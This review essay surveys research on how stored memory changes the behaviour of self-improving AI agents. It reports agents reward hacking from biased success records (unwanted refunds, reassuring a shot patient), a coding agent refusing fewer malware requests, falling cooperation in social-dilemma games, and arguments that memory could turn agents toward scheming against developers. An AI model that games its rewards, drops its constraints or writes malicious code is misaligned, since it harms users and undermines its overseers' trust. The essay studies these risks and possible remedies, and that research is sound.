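In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether misleading success marks lead agents to take harmful actions. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent three records marked as successes and three marked as failures, then a new request. In one medical case, the records favoured reassuring the patient. When a user said they had been shot, Gemini-2.5-Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

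The researchers call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent exploits a shortcut that earned high scores in the past. With memory, agents took such shortcuts in 71.8% of cases, averaged over the models, with GPT-5 doing so least often and Gemini-2.5-Pro most often. Without memory, the rate was zero for all seven models. That zero is of limited use as a comparison, because the judging model was told to judge whether memory led the agent to an inappropriate decision, which can hardly be true of an agent with no memory.

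The customer-service prompt also told the agent that an interaction succeeded if customer satisfaction reached 90. An agent that offered unwanted refunds was therefore pursuing its assigned goal, with records that showed how to reach it. Because the researchers wrote the records, the experiment shows how models respond to a biased store of records but not how often such bias arises.

In a second experiment, the agent built its own memory store over 100 simulated customer conversations. Every ten rounds, Shao and colleagues tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses jumped. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This fits the mechanism in the shop example, but the evidence comes from one run with only ten requests per test. It is also unclear how the simulated customers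 scored refunds, because the paper's scoring prompt is for a different scenario, in which a sales agent gets high marks only for lying about a drone.

A sudden change like this is hard to catch with occasional checks, but a slow one can also escape notice. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* gives a hypothetical example in which compliance with safety rules falls by 1% in each of 50 rounds of self-improvement, leaving about 61% of the original compliance (0.99⁵⁰).

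### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

An agent can also become less safe even when its records of success are correct. Shao and colleagues ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past work, through 50 software-repair problems three times. They then sent 160 requests for malicious software to the underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, with and without the accumulated memory.

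| Memory in the prompt | Refused | Produced working malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| From software repair | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| From software repair, with a reminder to decide independently | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The number of refused requests fell from 159 to 87. The repair problems were harmless, so a label for solving them did not need to include refusal. Refusals may have fallen because every stored example shows the agent doing what the task asked, so the store contains no case in which refusing was right.

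The memory also came with an instruction to learn from earlier successful tasks, while the prompt without memory only told the model it was a helpful coding assistant. No test used the same instruction with unrelated text of the same length, so the instruction or the longer prompt may have caused some of the drop.

The reminder that memories were "for reference only" reduced harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4% in the 40 handwritten cases. Behaviour improved in both experiments but remained much worse than without memory.

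*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar effect in a simulated household, where agents stored experience only from harmless tasks. The researchers tested them with harmful requests every 20 steps. Compliance rose sharply early on and never returned to its initial level for any model. Safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

### Longer histories and less cooperation

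Accurate records of other agents' behaviour can also lead to results that nobody wants. In a social dilemma, each player gains in a single round by acting selfishly ("defecting"), but all of them do better over many rounds if they cooperate. The result of one round is therefore a poor label for whether an action helps an agent earn the highest total reward.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four such games for up to 500 rounds. They told the agents to maximise long-term reward and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed high, mostly at 95% or more.

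Cooperation fell sharply in some models when they could see 80 past rounds instead of two. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 92.1% to 20.6%. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's rate fell from 51.2% to 9.5% and its average reward from 8.59 to 5.19, while Mistral-7B's rate fell by only three percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest that one defection provokes another, and that both then stay visible for many rounds and prompt further retaliation.

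To separate the effect of the history's content from that of its length, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so length alone had not caused the decline. But the invented rounds also made the partner look more trustworthy, and cooperating with a trustworthy partner is reasonable, so the recovery doesn't show that the agents had misread their real histories.

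In another test, a player shown two rounds of history played against one shown 80. The player with the longer history defected more. With Llama-4-Scout, its cooperation rate was 28 percentage points lower than its opponent's.

Reasoning before each move often made the problem worse. With 80 past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of Trust Game rounds when it reasoned and in all of them when it didn't. But in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, models trained to reason were the ones that resisted their earlier errors. Unlike an old total, which is irrelevant to the next addition, a past defection gives an agent a reason to retaliate.

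### Can memory change an agent's aims?

In these experiments, stored experience changed what agents did. Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that it could also change what they effectively aim for. An assistant that learns on the job is much more useful than one that forgets everything, so developers will build agents with lasting memory. Some of what those agents learn will change how they apply their values. Just as a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian, an agent trained to be helpful to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, store that conclusion and keep acting on it. Herd thinks such lessons would be hard to block without also blocking useful ones.

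Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers a more serious case, in which memory updates turn an AI that rarely schemes against its developers into one that schemes consistently. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that agents could pass goals to one another through a shared memory store.

There is much less evidence for changed aims than for changed conduct. Herd mainly cites anecdotes about chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and says researchers could test the idea with existing agents. The refund agent isn't clear evidence of a changed aim, because it may have wanted high ratings all along and only learned how to get them. The evidence would be stronger if the agent pursued the new aim in unfamiliar ways, including where the remembered action no longer worked.

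Training may make an agent's values robust to what it later remembers, and Liu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in one game, and with 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose to at least 95.9% in all four games.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public Goods (used in training) | 50.3% | 99.9% |
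| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever happened. It played only against copies of itself, so it is unknown how it would treat a partner that exploited it. At some shorter history lengths, cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma still collapsed in 12% to 25% of runs.

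Other evidence counts against relying on current training. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), agents that repeatedly earned high rewards by breaking their trained constraints soon abandoned those constraints, and existing reinforcement learning methods for alignment gave only limited protection. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* recommends developing training that gives agents a more robust character, but this proposal is untested. Herd agrees that aligning the underlying model still matters, since it remains central to any agent with memory.

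Another reply is that people can inspect a store and remove bad records, which is much harder to do with a model's weights. If the weights never change, restoring an earlier store restores the earlier agent, but it does not recover money the agent has already refunded. LUCID shows that correcting labels can improve later decisions. Shao and colleagues recommend permanent logs of every change and a way to return to a known safe version, but they did not test either.

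Inspection works best when a specific record can be identified as bad, such as the mistaken refund. It would be much less useful for the coding agent, whose memories all came from legitimate repairs. Even after a bad rule is deleted, the agent may derive it again from old trajectories. Attackers can also plant misleading records, so a store needs protection from outsiders as well as from the agent's own mistakes.

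Memory can also preserve good conduct. In the Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 3.4% of rounds when it could see no history and 92.7% when it could see two rounds, because players can reward cooperation only if they remember it. A long history can also sustain cooperation, but the evidence for this comes from cooperative rounds that the researchers invented. When the same model could see 80 real rounds, its average reward fell to less than half of what it had earned with two.
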